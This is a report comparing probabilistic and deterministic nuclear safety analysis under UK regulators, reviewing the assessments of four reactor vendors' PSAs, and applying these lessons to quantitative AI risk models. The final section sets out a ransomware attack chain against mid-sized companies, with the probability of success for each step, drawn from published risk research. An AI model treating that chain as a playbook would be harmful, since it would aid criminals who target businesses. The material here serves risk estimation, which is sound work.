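| Severe accident analysis | How an accident develops after the main protections fail, and what could limit it | How likely the accident is |

Suppose a reactor needs 100 kilograms of cooling water a second. One pump can deliver 101 and another 150. If both are equally likely to start and keep running, a PSA gives them the same failure probability. DBA would show that slight wear to the impeller could leave the smaller pump delivering too little water. But if both pumps had ample capacity and one was ten times more likely to break down, both could pass DBA without the difference in reliability showing up.

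British regulators used to rank the methods more openly. In *A Regulatory View of Deterministic Safety Analysis in the Nuclear Industry*, Trimble (2001), a principal inspector at ONR's predecessor, called deterministic analysis the "bedrock" of the safety case. Trimble valued PSA for comparisons and for its overview of the plant, but thought the numbers too uncertain to rely on heavily as a measure of total risk. ONR now describes the methods as complementary and does not want undue reliance on any one of them.

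### When the risk is low but a requirement is unmet

The invented reactor illustrates the first kind of conflict. Its frequency of off-site doses above 1,000 mSv, calculated earlier as 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year, is below the BSO. But the backup has a Class 3 control system and fails one time in ten. For a fault as frequent as loss of off-site power, ONR would expect the second means of protection to meet a higher standard, such as Class 2.

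Under guidance from the Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), a dutyholder cannot disregard the rules of design basis analysis (DBA) just because a plant meets its probabilistic safety analysis (PSA) targets. If a backup system falls short of those rules, the designers of a new plant would normally have to improve it. On an existing plant, the dutyholder has to identify the gap and either close it or justify it under the duty to reduce risks as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

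PSA can help with that justification. A Class 2 backup that failed one time in a hundred would reduce the fuel damage frequency from 6.8 × 10⁻⁶ to 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year. At £10 billion per accident, that reduction would be worth about £3.7 million over 60 years. If the full upgrade cost £50 million, the dutyholder might reasonably propose a cheaper, partial upgrade.

Adequate DBA would still be necessary, because the PSA result depends on deterministic calculations. The figure of 0.1 is the chance that the backup fails to operate. If nobody has shown that the backup can supply enough power in the worst conditions, it might run without failing and still not prevent fuel damage. In that case the fuel damage frequency would be 6.8 × 10⁻⁵ a year, ten times the PSA result.

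Probabilistic arguments can limit what design basis analysis has to cover. For example, a dutyholder might argue that a sound pipe is so unlikely to break when it is needed that analysts need not consider a break as a single failure. ONR may accept this if the sequence would have a frequency below 10⁻⁷ a year, but inspectors should ask whether the pipe could have corroded or whether maintenance staff could have left it blocked.

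ONR is more wary of arguments that depend on good luck. Suppose a crane might drop its load, but this would matter only if a fuel container were underneath. A PSA can account for the fraction of time a container is there. In DBA, an inspector would ask what prevents staff from lifting loads over the container.

### When PSA finds a dominant sequence

Now suppose the dutyholder has upgraded the backup and the deterministic case is complete. Both diesels and the backup are in one building, which withstands the 10,000-year earthquake. Stronger earthquakes have a frequency of 10⁻⁴ a year, and one in twenty of them would cut off the grid and destroy the building. This adds 5 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the fuel damage frequency, almost 90% of the new total.

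Inspectors should concentrate on such a contributor and ask whether the dutyholder could practicably reduce it. ONR describes a dominant sequence review, in which analysts go through the most frequent accident sequences, note any optimism or pessimism in the model for each one, suggest improvements and calculate how much these would help. In this example, they would first check the one-in-twenty estimate, since earthquake models are often pessimistic. If the check supported the estimate, the dutyholder could not dismiss the result by pointing out that the building meets the design basis.

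The measure with the largest calculated benefit is not always the best choice. ONR mentions options that are difficult to operate, rely on untested technology or take longer to deliver. Suppose the dutyholder could strengthen the building in one year, halving the earthquake risk, or move the backup to a new building in six years, cutting the risk by nine-tenths:

| Remaining life of the plant | Probability of fuel damage from earthquakes if strengthened | Probability of fuel damage from earthquakes if moved |
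|---|---|---|
| 8 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.1 × 10⁻⁵ |
| 20 years | 5.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 3.7 × 10⁻⁵ |

Strengthening is better for the plant with eight years left, although moving the backup would eventually give a much lower annual risk.

### When nobody knows what is in the building

Some old waste stores are too poorly understood for either method to work well. Suppose the frequency of a roof failure at one store could be anywhere from 10⁻⁵ to 10⁻² a year, and the resulting dose to someone off the site could be from 0.5 to 50 mSv. The average dose per year could then vary by a factor of 100,000. Analysts could calculate a central value, but they would learn very little about the store from it.

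The bounding analysis mentioned earlier is useful here, as is ONR's policy of concentrating on the hazard when the risk is very uncertain. If the size of the hazard is uncertain too, ONR tells inspectors to expect suitably pessimistic assumptions. In this case, the dutyholder would assume a dose of 50 mSv. Under the levels in the earlier table, the store would need DBA unless the dutyholder could show that the roof would fail less often than once in 10,000 years.

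The same comparison shows that sampling the waste would be worthwhile. If samples proved that the dose could not exceed 1 mSv, the store would not need DBA for this fault, however often it might occur. The dutyholder would still have to make reasonably practicable improvements, but it could decide on them without first settling how often the roof might fail.

ONR also warns that conservative analysis can lead to less appropriate improvements than realistic analysis would. A dutyholder that assumed the worst about the waste, for example, might spend years designing a stronger roof when it would be safer to start emptying the store.

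### Practical elimination

For accidents that could cause a large or early release, ONR wants deterministic and probabilistic arguments to support the same conclusion. An early release is one that happens before protective actions, such as evacuation, can take full effect. The International Atomic Energy Agency calls on designers of new nuclear power plants to "practically eliminate" the conditions that could lead to either kind of release. ONR applies this expectation in full only to new facilities, but operators of existing facilities with the potential for such releases should consider it at their periodic reviews.

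Designers can sometimes make an accident physically impossible. For example, they could rule out a hydrogen explosion by choosing materials that do not produce hydrogen in accident conditions. They would still need severe accident analysis to prove it.

Otherwise, they have to show with high confidence that the release is extremely unlikely. ONR states that this "cannot be purely a probabilistic test". ONR sets no numerical criterion, so dutyholders propose their own. Suppose the vendor of the invented reactor, with its upgraded backup, chooses a criterion of 10⁻⁷ a year. Excluding earthquakes, the fuel damage frequency is 6.8 × 10⁻⁷ a year. If the containment fails in one accident in ten, the release frequency is 6.8 × 10⁻⁸ a year, so the design appears to meet the criterion.

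But if the containment's cooling system depended on the same backup, the containment would fail whenever the backup did, and the release frequency would be 6.8 × 10⁻⁷, well above the vendor's target. The vendor therefore also needs a deterministic argument that the plant has defence in depth, meaning several robust, independent layers of protection.

Counting the layers of protection does not show how reliable they are together. Three independent layers that each failed one time in ten would let through one fault in every thousand. PSA can show whether the layers' combined reliability is high enough for the faults they have to stop.

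The hardest case is a sudden, catastrophic failure of the reactor pressure vessel, the steel container around the core, because no later layer of protection could act in time. Designers have to rely on deterministic arguments that the vessel will not fail, and use PSA to compare the estimated risk from vessel failure with the risk from other faults.

The 2026 draft of the SAPs would make practical elimination one of ONR's key principles, but ONR accepts that demonstrating it with both probabilistic and deterministic arguments may not be proportionate for every facility.

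### The case for risk-informed regulation

The NRC originally regulated American reactors mainly through deterministic rules. It now also uses PRA results in many decisions, an approach it calls risk-informed regulation. Its Regulatory Guide 1.174, first issued in 1998, applies when an operator wants to change the basis on which the NRC licensed its plant. The operator has to show that:

- the plant will still comply with the regulations, unless the operator is asking for an exemption
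- the change is consistent with defence in depth
- the plant keeps sufficient safety margins
- any increase in risk is small
- the operator will monitor the effects

The guide treats an increase in core damage frequency below 10⁻⁶ a year as very small. It allows increases between 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁵ if the plant's total is below 10⁻⁴. The NRC would not normally consider an increase above 10⁻⁵.

The argument for giving PRA this role has four steps:

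1. Deterministic rules already contain judgements about probability.
2. These judgements are crude, because a rule treats very different risks alike.
3. Operators who follow the rules therefore spend too much on some risks and too little on others.
4. PRA makes the judgements explicit, so other people can check and correct them.

ONR's rule about frequent faults supports the first step, since ONR justifies it by calculating with frequencies. The single failure rule is an example of the second. It requires the plant to survive any one failure, however improbable, but generally not two independent failures, even if both machines are unreliable.

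Some historical evidence supports the third step. Early American design rules concentrated on the largest possible pipe break. In 1975 the Reactor Safety Study, the first large PRA of nuclear power plants, found that smaller breaks and ordinary faults contributed more to the risk. Four years later, the accident at Three Mile Island began with a minor fault and a relief valve that stuck open. The open valve had much the same effect as a small break.

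Defenders of deterministic rules can cite the same accident. Three Mile Island's designers had not allowed for burning hydrogen in the containment, but Trimble points out that the building survived because its design was conservative. A PRA could not have counted that extra strength as protection against a threat its analysts had left out. Risk-informed regulators can answer that this is why Regulatory Guide 1.174 protects safety margins separately from the calculated risk. It is still difficult to decide how much margin is enough without knowing what it may have to withstand.

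ONR accepts much of the fourth step because it recognises that PSA can reveal hidden uncertainties. But deterministic analysts can also make their uncertainties explicit, and some now do this by running a realistic computer model many times with different inputs and reporting the spread of results. ONR tells inspectors to be open-minded about this method, although the method currently takes a great deal of work.

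### The case against calculated reliability

John Downer, a sociologist who studies high-risk technologies, makes a more basic objection in his book *Rational Accidents*. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Some technologies must almost never fail, because a single failure could be catastrophic.
2. Nobody can test or operate them for long enough in advance to demonstrate such reliability.
3. Engineers therefore have to infer it from models and tests, which depend on theories about how the technology behaves.
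4. Some of those theories will be wrong in ways that nobody could reasonably have foreseen, so no one can calculate how often such errors will cause an accident.

Downer accepts that engineers can build extremely reliable machines, and jet airliners are his main example. He attributes their record largely to decades of service by large fleets of similar aircraft, during which manufacturers changed the designs slowly and investigators learned from many crashes. Reactors are fewer and more varied, and society cannot accept enough accidents to learn from them in the same way.

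The accident record can establish little about any one design, so the second step is hard to dispute for a figure such as 10⁻⁷ a year. Supporters of PSA have a stronger case against the conclusion drawn from the fourth. Engineers can also be wrong about physics in a deterministic analysis, for example when they choose the design earthquake, so refusing to calculate probabilities does not avoid the problem. Regulators also have to decide which improvements to require, and an imperfect ranking of risks may help them more than no ranking.

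They can add that comparisons of risk are more trustworthy than totals. If an unknown flaw would add 10⁻⁵ a year to a plant's risk both with and without a modification, it does not affect the difference between the two. The sceptic's best reply is that the modification might remove the margin that would have contained the flaw. The PSA would then underestimate both the total risk and the risk added by the modification.

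Downer's objection is therefore strongest against using a tiny calculated frequency to dismiss an accident as negligible or to justify removing a safeguard, and much weaker against using PSA to find faults that need more protection.

### Where British practice falls

ONR is more willing to use PSA to justify adding protection than removing it. A dutyholder cannot use a low calculated risk to excuse poor design basis analysis (DBA), and it cannot ignore an accident sequence that dominates the risk, even if its DBA is complete.

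The American and British approaches differ on a proposal to test the invented reactor's diesels less often. With the original backup, testing both less often would raise the fuel damage frequency by 5.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. This falls within the NRC's range for a small increase, so the NRC could approve the proposal if it met the guide's other conditions. British law has no equivalent range. At £10 billion per accident, the extra risk costs £54,000 a year. With a disproportion factor of 2, the operator could justify the change on cost only if it saved more than about £108,000 a year, and ONR would not accept that calculation as the whole argument.

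British practice on severe accidents is closer to what a sceptic would want, because the rules on radiation emergencies require operators to consider accidents in their emergency planning regardless of how rare they are. An error in a calculated frequency should therefore not leave a site without any plan.

ONR still relies on very low frequencies when it lets dutyholders leave faults out of the design basis. It acknowledges that a claimed frequency of around 10⁻⁵ a year is likely to be very uncertain or based on little data. Inspectors are supposed to treat the cut-off as approximate and check whether a slightly more frequent or more severe fault would change the design. This is a reasonable precaution when other equipment would still limit the damage. It offers much less protection against pressure vessel failure, because the safety case depends on engineers being right that the vessel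 will not break.

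## What ONR found in reactor vendors' analyses

ONR has assessed the PSAs of four large reactor designs through generic design assessment (GDA): EDF and AREVA's UK EPR, Westinghouse's AP1000, Hitachi-GE's UK ABWR, and the UK HPR1000 from China General Nuclear Power Corporation (CGN), EDF and a partner company. ONR accepted all four designs, but it first made Westinghouse rebuild its main model and warned Hitachi-GE that its PSA could prevent acceptance.

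### How generic design assessment works

All four designs went through GDA in four steps. After preparation in Step 1, inspectors examined the vendor's main safety claims in Step 2, the arguments for them in Step 3 and the evidence in Step 4. For a PSA, the evidence is the data and the details of how analysts applied their methods.

For the UK EPR, inspectors sampled seven accident sequence models and the fault trees for five systems. If ONR is satisfied at the end of its assessment, it issues a design acceptance confirmation (DAC), although a company still needs a site licence to build the reactor. In 2011 ONR published 31 unresolved issues for the UK EPR and gave the AP1000 an interim DAC with 51 unresolved issues.

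ONR has several ways of recording a shortfall:

| Record | When ONR uses it | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| Regulatory query | An inspector needs information or an explanation | The vendor answers, sometimes with new analysis |
| Regulatory observation | A shortfall needs a specific piece of work | The vendor agrees a plan and carries it out |
| Regulatory issue | A serious shortfall could prevent acceptance | The vendor has to resolve it during GDA |
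| GDA issue | An important matter is still open after Step 4 | The vendor has to resolve it before ONR issues a DAC |
| Assessment finding | The matter does not undermine the generic case but needs site information or a licensee's decision | The future licensee resolves it and ONR monitors progress |
| Minor shortfall | The problem usually concerns documents or processes | ONR expects the licensee to fix it but does not monitor progress directly |

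The number of assessment findings is a poor guide to the quality of a PSA. ONR made 46 findings for the UK EPR and 11 for the UK ABWR (*Step 4 Assessment of Probabilistic Safety Analysis*, 2017), but one of the 11 requires the licensee to work through a separate annex of other shortfalls.

### The UK EPR

EDF and AREVA submitted a PSA with 168 Level 1 event trees, 128 Level 2 event trees and a Level 3 analysis. ONR's *Step 4 Probabilistic Safety Analysis Assessment* (2011) described it as a large PSA to modern standards and raised no GDA issue about it. The inspector considered the direct link between Levels 1 and 2 a particular strength. If an accident began with the loss of a cooling system, for example, the model would not treat that system as available to protect the containment.

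The core damage frequency was 7.1 × 10⁻⁷ a year, three quarters of it from internal faults. ONR's summary does not give a large release frequency, but the nearest equivalent, the frequency of off-site doses above 1,000 mSv, was 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ a year. The results were below the BSOs for Targets 7, 8 and 9, by more than a factor of ten in most dose bands.

The margin was much smaller for Target 9, where the estimate was also 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ a year and the BSO is 10⁻⁷. None of these figures included earthquakes. EDF and AREVA had instead done a seismic margins assessment, which tests whether a plant could withstand an earthquake of a chosen strength. They found that the plant could comfortably withstand an earthquake 1.6 times as strong as the design earthquake, but this method does not produce an accident frequency.

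ONR made a rough estimate by combining the strength of the electrical switchgear, the weakest item in the assessment, with a typical British earthquake hazard curve. The estimated core damage frequency was of the same order as those of the other major contributors, although ONR thought it was probably too high. If earthquakes damaged the core once in ten million years and a quarter of those accidents killed 100 people or more, they would add 2.5 × 10⁻⁸ a year, enough to take the total above the Target 9 BSO. ONR's conclusion that the design met this BSO was therefore generous, because the PSA left out earthquakes.

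The Level 3 analysis was also basic. EDF and AREVA used a 1982 study of the proposed reactor at Sizewell to identify releases that could kill 100 people, and they did not account for the probability of different weather. ONR asked the Health Protection Agency to repeat the calculations. The results broadly agreed, so ONR accepted the analysis for GDA but did not consider it state of the art. The agency's work also suggested that some releases might kill many more than 100 people.

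#### What EDF and AREVA changed

ONR raised five regulatory observations about the PSA. Two of them led EDF and AREVA to add maintenance outages and a complete break of a main coolant pipe, both of which they had left out of the main results.

ONR also found that the analysts had multiplied the frequency of each fire by the chance that the suppression system failed, and entered only the product in the model. This can hide a support system shared by the fire-fighting equipment and the reactor's safety systems. EDF and AREVA remodelled two fires with suppression shown separately and found no increase in core damage frequency.

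Poor records were a more persistent problem. The analysts had updated the model without fully updating its documentation, and their log of changes was too brief to connect the two. The time allowed for operators to start a low-pressure injection system was 60 minutes in one document and 120 in another. Inspectors had to follow a chain of references to find the calculations for accidents in which the reactor fails to shut down. EDF and AREVA responded with a fuller log, a list of current documents and a procedure for updating the model.

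The largest change to the plant was a new non-computerised safety system. EDF and AREVA added it as a backup to the computerised protection after ONR raised a regulatory issue about the design's control and instrumentation. They reworked the whole PSA to include the system and assigned it a failure probability of 10⁻³ per demand.

ONR then asked whether the plant relied anywhere on a failure probability below 10⁻³ when only one measurement, such as pressure, would trigger protection. Searching every cutset for such cases would have been laborious, so EDF and AREVA added a failure with probability 10⁻³ for each measurement and ran the model again. The results remained in line with the BSOs for Target 9 and the highest Target 8 dose band.

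PSA had already influenced other parts of the design. The designers had used it to justify two extra diesel generators for a complete loss of power, another main feedwater pump, and different types of equipment for shutting down the reactor.

#### What ONR left to the licensee

ONR made its own rough tests of some of the remaining shortfalls to help decide which mattered most:

| Shortfall | What ONR tested or considered | Effect on the risk |
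|---|---|---|
| No fires or floods during shutdown | Results for the American version of the EPR | Small |
| No failures of ventilation | French and American EPR studies | Small to moderate, depending on how fast rooms heat up |
| No containment cooling in some sequences | Assuming that all the affected sequences damage the core | Moderate |
| Control faults that start an accident and also disable protection | Assuming that the shared control logic fails | Moderate |
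| Shared uncertainty ignored for leaks that bypass the containment | Multiplying the frequency of these leaks by ten | Moderate effect on large releases |

ONR did not intend these tests to produce an alternative risk estimate. They are reassuring about each shortfall individually but less so about their combined effect, since several moderate increases in estimated risk could add up.

Each assessment finding had a deadline tied to construction. The licensee had to include ventilation in the analysis before safety equipment arrived on site, and fires and floods during shutdown before fuel arrived. It had until fuel loading to remove the artificial asymmetries, and the new Hinkley Point C model no longer has them.

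### The AP1000

HSE's *Westinghouse AP 1000 Step 2 PSA Assessment* concluded that the techniques in Westinghouse's PSA were consistent with the SAPs. But by the end of Step 4 in 2011, ONR had found a basic problem with how Westinghouse had applied the techniques. The success criteria, which define how much equipment has to work after each fault, came from the AP600, an earlier and much less powerful reactor.

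A more powerful reactor produces more heat after shutdown, so it may need more equipment or give operators less time to act. ONR made the success criteria a formal GDA issue, GI-AP1000-PSA-01. It called for design-specific analysis in its notice of the issue, *Success Criteria for the Probabilistic Safety Analysis (PSA)*.

Westinghouse paused its application and returned in 2014. It then had to:

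- identify the initiating events again
- calculate how the AP1000 itself would respond to them
- build new event trees
- document the basis for the time available to operators

ONR's *Success Criteria for the Probabilistic Safety Analysis for the Westinghouse AP1000® Reactor* (2017) describes the result as essentially a new model, which covered internal faults at power. The shutdown analysis had also used AP600 criteria, but ONR agreed to a smaller check of that analysis, covering four faults, including a loss of off-site power while the reactor's coolant was partly drained.

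Westinghouse claimed that, for internal faults at power, the core damage frequency was below the Target 8 BSO and the large release frequency was below the Target 9 BSO (presumably 10⁻⁶ and 10⁻⁷ a year, respectively). ONR thought the design might meet both BSOs for these faults, but wanted the remaining shortfalls resolved before it could confirm this. It expected the total risk, including hazards and other operating states, to exceed both BSOs but stay well below the BSLs.

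ONR closed the issue with 12 assessment findings and four minor shortfalls. The future licensee would have to validate the data on operator errors, run more accident simulations, and look again at common cause failures and leaks that bypass the containment. ONR found no major part of the plant for which Westinghouse needed to consider an alternative design. Westinghouse did improve the AP1000's backup control system during GDA, but it did so in response to issues about deterministic fault analysis.

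### The UK ABWR

ONR was concerned about Hitachi-GE's PSA early on. Modern Power Systems reported that, at Step 2, ONR did not have enough information to understand the reactor's risk profile. At Step 3, inspectors found shortfalls in every technical area. The PSA was missing initiating events for shutdown and the spent fuel pool, its fire and flood analyses covered only a reactor at power, and it included no analysis of faults elsewhere in the plant.

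Inspectors also doubted whether Hitachi-GE could correct this without major improvements to its expertise and quality assurance. In July 2015 ONR raised a regulatory issue on the PSA, RI-ABWR-0002, because the shortfalls could have prevented ONR from accepting the design.

Hitachi-GE expanded its PSA team, wrote new procedures and brought in outside experts for a peer review based on the American standard. It delivered a new Level 1 model for internal faults at power in September 2015 and kept revising and extending the PSA until 2017. ONR's contractors examined samples of the work, and its inspectors visited Hitachi-GE in Japan to check how the company tracked assumptions and design changes. ONR closed the issue in April 2017, according to World Nuclear News' *UK ABWR clears last Regulatory Issue* (2017), and accepted the design that December.

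#### Results above the BSO

The new PSA gave a core damage frequency of 4.3 × 10⁻⁶ a year, including fuel damage in the spent fuel pool, and a large release frequency of 1.6 × 10⁻⁶. This table compares its other results with those for the UK EPR:

| Measure, per year | BSO | UK EPR, without earthquakes | UK ABWR, with earthquakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk off the site (Target 7) | 10⁻⁶ | 1.7 × 10⁻⁷ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
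| Doses of 0.1–1 mSv (Target 8) | 10⁻² | 1.4 × 10⁻³ | 1.4 × 10⁻³ |
| Doses of 1–10 mSv | 10⁻³ | 1.3 × 10⁻⁵ | 2.4 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Doses of 10–100 mSv | 10⁻⁴ | 1.2 × 10⁻⁶ | 6.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Doses of 100–1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁵ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁷ | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Doses above 1,000 mSv | 10⁻⁶ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 100 or more deaths (Target 9) | 10⁻⁷ | 8.0 × 10⁻⁸ | 2.1 × 10⁻⁶ |

The UK ABWR's result exceeded the BSO in the highest dose band, and its Target 9 result was 21 times the BSO. ONR described the Target 9 result as about an order of magnitude below the BSL of 10⁻⁵, but the factor is closer to five. Because the result exceeded the BSO, the inspector paid extra attention to whether Hitachi-GE had made large releases as unlikely as was reasonably practicable.

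On these figures, an accident killing 100 people is 26 times as likely at a UK ABWR as at a UK EPR. But the two PSAs covered different things, and most of the UK ABWR's total came from hazards:

| Cause | Frequency of 100 or more deaths per year | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal faults | 1.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 9% |
| Fires and floods | 8.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 42% |
| Earthquakes | 1.04 × 10⁻⁶ | 49% |

With earthquakes excluded, the UK ABWR's frequency would be about 13 times the UK EPR's. Both the designs and the methods may account for some of the remaining difference, since EDF and AREVA analysed fires and floods only building by building.

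The individual risks are also hard to compare. EDF and AREVA multiplied the frequency in each dose band by the risk of death from the highest dose in the band. Their total matches this calculation if every dose above 1,000 mSv is assumed to be fatal. The same method would give 2.6 × 10⁻⁶ a year for the UK ABWR, which is above the BSO and 12 times Hitachi-GE's figure. Hitachi-GE's result is probably lower because its analysis allowed for changes in wind and weather.

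The frequency of accidents killing at least 100 people was about 30% higher than the large release frequency, mainly because Hitachi-GE did not classify some of the releases that could kill 100 people as large. Using the large release frequency for Target 9 would therefore have understated the risk.

#### Refined calculations and untested assumptions

The first fire and flood results were much worse. Together, fires and floods contributed 3.2 × 10⁻⁶ a year to the frequency of accidents killing 100 people or more, which would have brought the total to 4.4 × 10⁻⁶ a year. Before the end of GDA, Hitachi-GE removed some pessimistic assumptions and took credit for more protective measures, and the total fell by half. The company also redefined the release categories, so the two totals are not exactly comparable.

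The lower figure for fires depended partly on assumptions about where cables would run and how barriers would perform in a backup building. ONR warned that the future licensee would have to make sure the finished plant matched these assumptions.

Other assumptions needed confirmation. Hitachi-GE relied on a purchase specification for the Japanese version of the design when it assumed that certain valves could close against the reactor's full pressure. It explained the plant's lack of a carbon monoxide detector by assuming that builders would use basaltic concrete, which would produce little carbon monoxide if molten fuel eroded it.

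Some assumptions made the risk look too high. For example, the PSA assumed that the emergency core cooling system would fail if the containment failed. If engineers could show that the system would survive, the large release frequency might fall considerably.

Hitachi-GE used the PSA to improve the design during GDA and concluded that no further reasonably practicable measures remained at that stage. ONR found no major area that needed more analysis before it accepted the design. It still expected the future licensee to consider further options early in the next stage, including some that the PSA had already identified.

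### The UK HPR1000 and small modular reactors

CGN and its partners proposed the UK HPR1000 for Bradwell in Essex. GDA began in 2017, and ONR published its first review of the PSA, *Step 2 Assessment of the Probabilistic Safety Analysis of the UK HPR1000*, in 2018. The design entered Step 4 in February 2020. In its final report on issues spanning several technical subjects, ONR judged the generic safety case adequate and recommended a DAC, which it issued in 2022. That recommendation covered much more than the PSA, so it is weak evidence of the PSA model's quality.

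ONR now carries out GDA in three steps, and the Rolls-Royce SMR entered the last, the detailed assessment, in 2024. At Step 2, ONR decided not to compare the reactor's limited PSA directly with Targets 7, 8 and 9. This was more cautious than its approach to the UK EPR, whose results it had compared with the same targets even though the analysis left out earthquakes.

Holtec's SMR-300 and GE Vernova Hitachi's BWRX-300 have also reached Step 2. Their vendors asked for only the first two steps, which do not lead to a DAC. The BWRX-300's PSA had informed the design but was not yet fully mature. A favourable Step 2 conclusion should carry limited weight, since Westinghouse also received one before ONR found the problem with its success criteria.

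### Faults that recur

Many of the same weaknesses appear in the UK EPR, AP1000 and UK ABWR assessments:

| Subject | UK EPR | AP1000 | UK ABWR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | No fires or floods during shutdown | New model covered only internal faults at power | Missing initiating events and no analysis of faults away from the reactor, until Hitachi-GE added them |
| Success criteria and equipment performance | Many supporting calculations came from the Finnish EPR | Criteria came from the AP600 | Some valve performance came from a Japanese specification |
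| Hazards | No earthquake frequencies, and fires modelled by building | Full analysis left for licensing | Lower fire results depended on unconfirmed design features |
| Human reliability | Mostly assumptions, with no task analysis | Data on operator errors needed validation | Analysis was not fully up to date with the final GDA position |
| Quality and review | Documents did not match the model | Earlier model was hard to trace to its supporting analysis | Weak quality assurance, followed by an external peer review |

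Some of these weaknesses are hard to avoid before anyone has written the operating procedures or routed the cables, but vendors could have avoided others. Westinghouse already had a design for the AP1000 when it used success criteria from the AP600, and EDF and AREVA could have kept their documents consistent with their model.

EDF and AREVA used studies of the Finnish EPR at a thermal power of 4,300 megawatts, although the UK EPR would produce 4,500. ONR tested the effect of this difference on one type of accident and found that it was small, but warned that it could be larger across a wider range of faults. It left the issue as an assessment finding. ONR was less concerned about these studies than about the AP600 criteria, probably because the Finnish reactor was a version of the same design with almost the same power.

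External peer review can help a vendor find such problems before ONR does, but it does not replace ONR's own assessment. Hitachi-GE's reviewers covered each technical area, but ONR found further shortfalls. It also found that the PSA did not make clear which of the reviewers' comments were still open. Hitachi-GE explained that it had dealt with most of the comments and thought the rest would have little effect on its conclusions.

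### Whether a low result protected the vendor

ONR challenged the UK EPR model in detail even though most of its results were far below the BSOs. EDF and AREVA had argued that fires and floods during shutdown were negligible because more staff would be present to notice them. ONR replied that those staff might also cause more fires and floods, and that more safety equipment would be out of service. ONR's own rough test suggested that the effect on total risk was small, but it still required the analysis because the licensee would need the results to write safe shutdown procedures.

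The low figures affected how much work EDF and AREVA had to finish during GDA. ONR repeatedly accepted parts of the PSA as adequate for that stage because correcting them seemed unlikely to change the overall result much. For Level 3, where the claimed risks were below the BSOs, the inspector concentrated on checking those claims.

Low results helped Westinghouse less, because ONR could not rely on a model built with another reactor's success criteria. Even after Westinghouse replaced the model, ONR did not assume that low figures for internal faults at power meant the total risk was below the BSOs.

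ONR would not begin a detailed assessment of Hitachi-GE's original PSA. It accepted the UK ABWR once the company had produced a credible model, even though the new model's result for Target 9 was 21 times the BSO.

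## What the practice implies for quantitative models of AI risk

In 2025 researchers published several methods for applying probabilistic safety analysis to general-purpose AI systems, such as large language models (LLMs). Analysts use these methods to estimate how often AI might contribute to serious harm and how bad the harm would be. They have much less data than reactor vendors, so many of their inputs come from expert judgement. As with Hitachi-GE's PSA, it makes sense to check whether the risk model is credible before looking at its result.

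### Bands instead of precise probabilities

*Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (Wisakanto, Rogero and colleagues, 2025) keeps much of the structure of a nuclear analysis. An assessor starts with a feature of the AI system that could lead to harm, such as its knowledge of software flaws or its access to the internet, and traces the steps to an effect on people or infrastructure. The assessor can also work backwards from the harm, as in a fault tree. For each pathway, the assessor records the evidence and assumptions, then chooses levels of likelihood and severity.

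The levels are wide bands, because a precise probability for an unprecedented event would suggest knowledge that nobody has. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (Murray, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework's basic calculation as a product of three probabilities: that the system has a capability, that someone misuses it, and that the misuse causes harm. If an assessor put these at 0.2, 0.1 and 0.01, the result would be 2 × 10⁻⁴. If each could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, the result could be wrong by a factor of 27.

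Wisakanto and colleagues avoid giving a single combined figure for the whole system because it would hide differences between types of harm. ONR's dose bands serve a similar purpose by separating frequent small releases from rare large ones.

### A ransomware model, step by step

SaferAI, an AI risk management organisation, produces numerical estimates with ranges. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (Murray, Quarks and colleagues, 2025) presents nine models of AI-assisted cyberattacks. The most fully documented example covers ransomware attacks on companies with 75 to 250 employees. In it, a criminal group of about ten people breaks in through a flaw in an internet-facing system, copies the company's files, encrypts the originals and demands payment.

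The analysts first estimated the losses without AI. They assumed that about 700 criminal groups and individuals use ransomware supplied by other criminals. They judged that about 200 were groups of the right size, 80 of the 200 attacked companies like these, 32 of the 80 both stole and encrypted data, and 10 of the 32 got in through software flaws. They estimated that each group made 200 attempts a year.

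An attempt succeeds only if the group completes every step. Each probability below assumes that the previous step worked:

| Step | Most likely probability of success |
|---|---|
| Break in through a software flaw | 60% |
| Run malicious code | 50% |
| Gain administrator rights | 70% |
| Explore the network | 85% |
| Spread to other machines | 65% |
| Collect valuable files | 90% |
| Control the attack from outside | 90% |
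| Copy the files out | 85% |
| Encrypt the data | 80% |

The product is 0.064, so about one attempt in 16 succeeds. A successful attack costs about $0.8 million, mostly for recovery and lost business. The annual losses are then:

10 × 200 × 0.064 × $0.8 million ≈ $102 million

To estimate the effect of AI, the analysts used two benchmarks, or standard sets of test tasks. Cybench has 40 tasks in the style of hacking competitions, and BountyBench has 40 real software vulnerabilities. Nine of the 43 cybersecurity experts they approached agreed to take part. The analysts might ask them, for example, how likely the group would be to gain administrator rights if its AI could solve benchmark tasks up to a certain difficulty. For each question, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the truth lay between those two values. They then discussed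 their answers in a workshop and estimated again.

With ten factors and five levels of difficulty, the scenario could require 50 estimates from each expert. In *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, SaferAI estimates that this process costs $10,000 and takes eight weeks for one scenario. For the other eight scenarios, the analysts used an LLM to simulate five experts with different backgrounds, such as a malware specialist and an intelligence analyst. They also ran the simulated experts on the ransomware scenario to compare them with the human experts. The detailed results they published for AI-assisted ransomware come from the simulated experts.

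Finally, the analysts fitted a distribution to each set of estimates and ran a Monte Carlo simulation. For criminals using the best AI of late 2025, the most likely loss was $103 million a year. The 5th percentile was $8.8 million and the 95th was $1.75 billion, about 200 times higher.

### Which number is the estimate?

The result of $103 million is almost the same as the $102 million without AI, which might suggest that AI makes no difference. But the two figures are not comparable. The baseline is a product of the most likely inputs, while the AI figure is the peak of a simulated distribution. Multiplying the most likely inputs in both cases gives:

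| | Without AI | With the best AI of late 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 10 | 12 |
| Attempts per group per year | 200 | 215 |
| Chance that an attempt succeeds | 6.4% | 11% |
| Cost of a successful attack | $0.8 million | $0.9 million |
| Annual losses | $102 million | About $260 million |

On this basis, AI makes the losses about two and a half times as large. The simulated peak is lower, probably because the ranges for some of the step probabilities extend far down. For example, the range for running malicious code was 10% to 92%.

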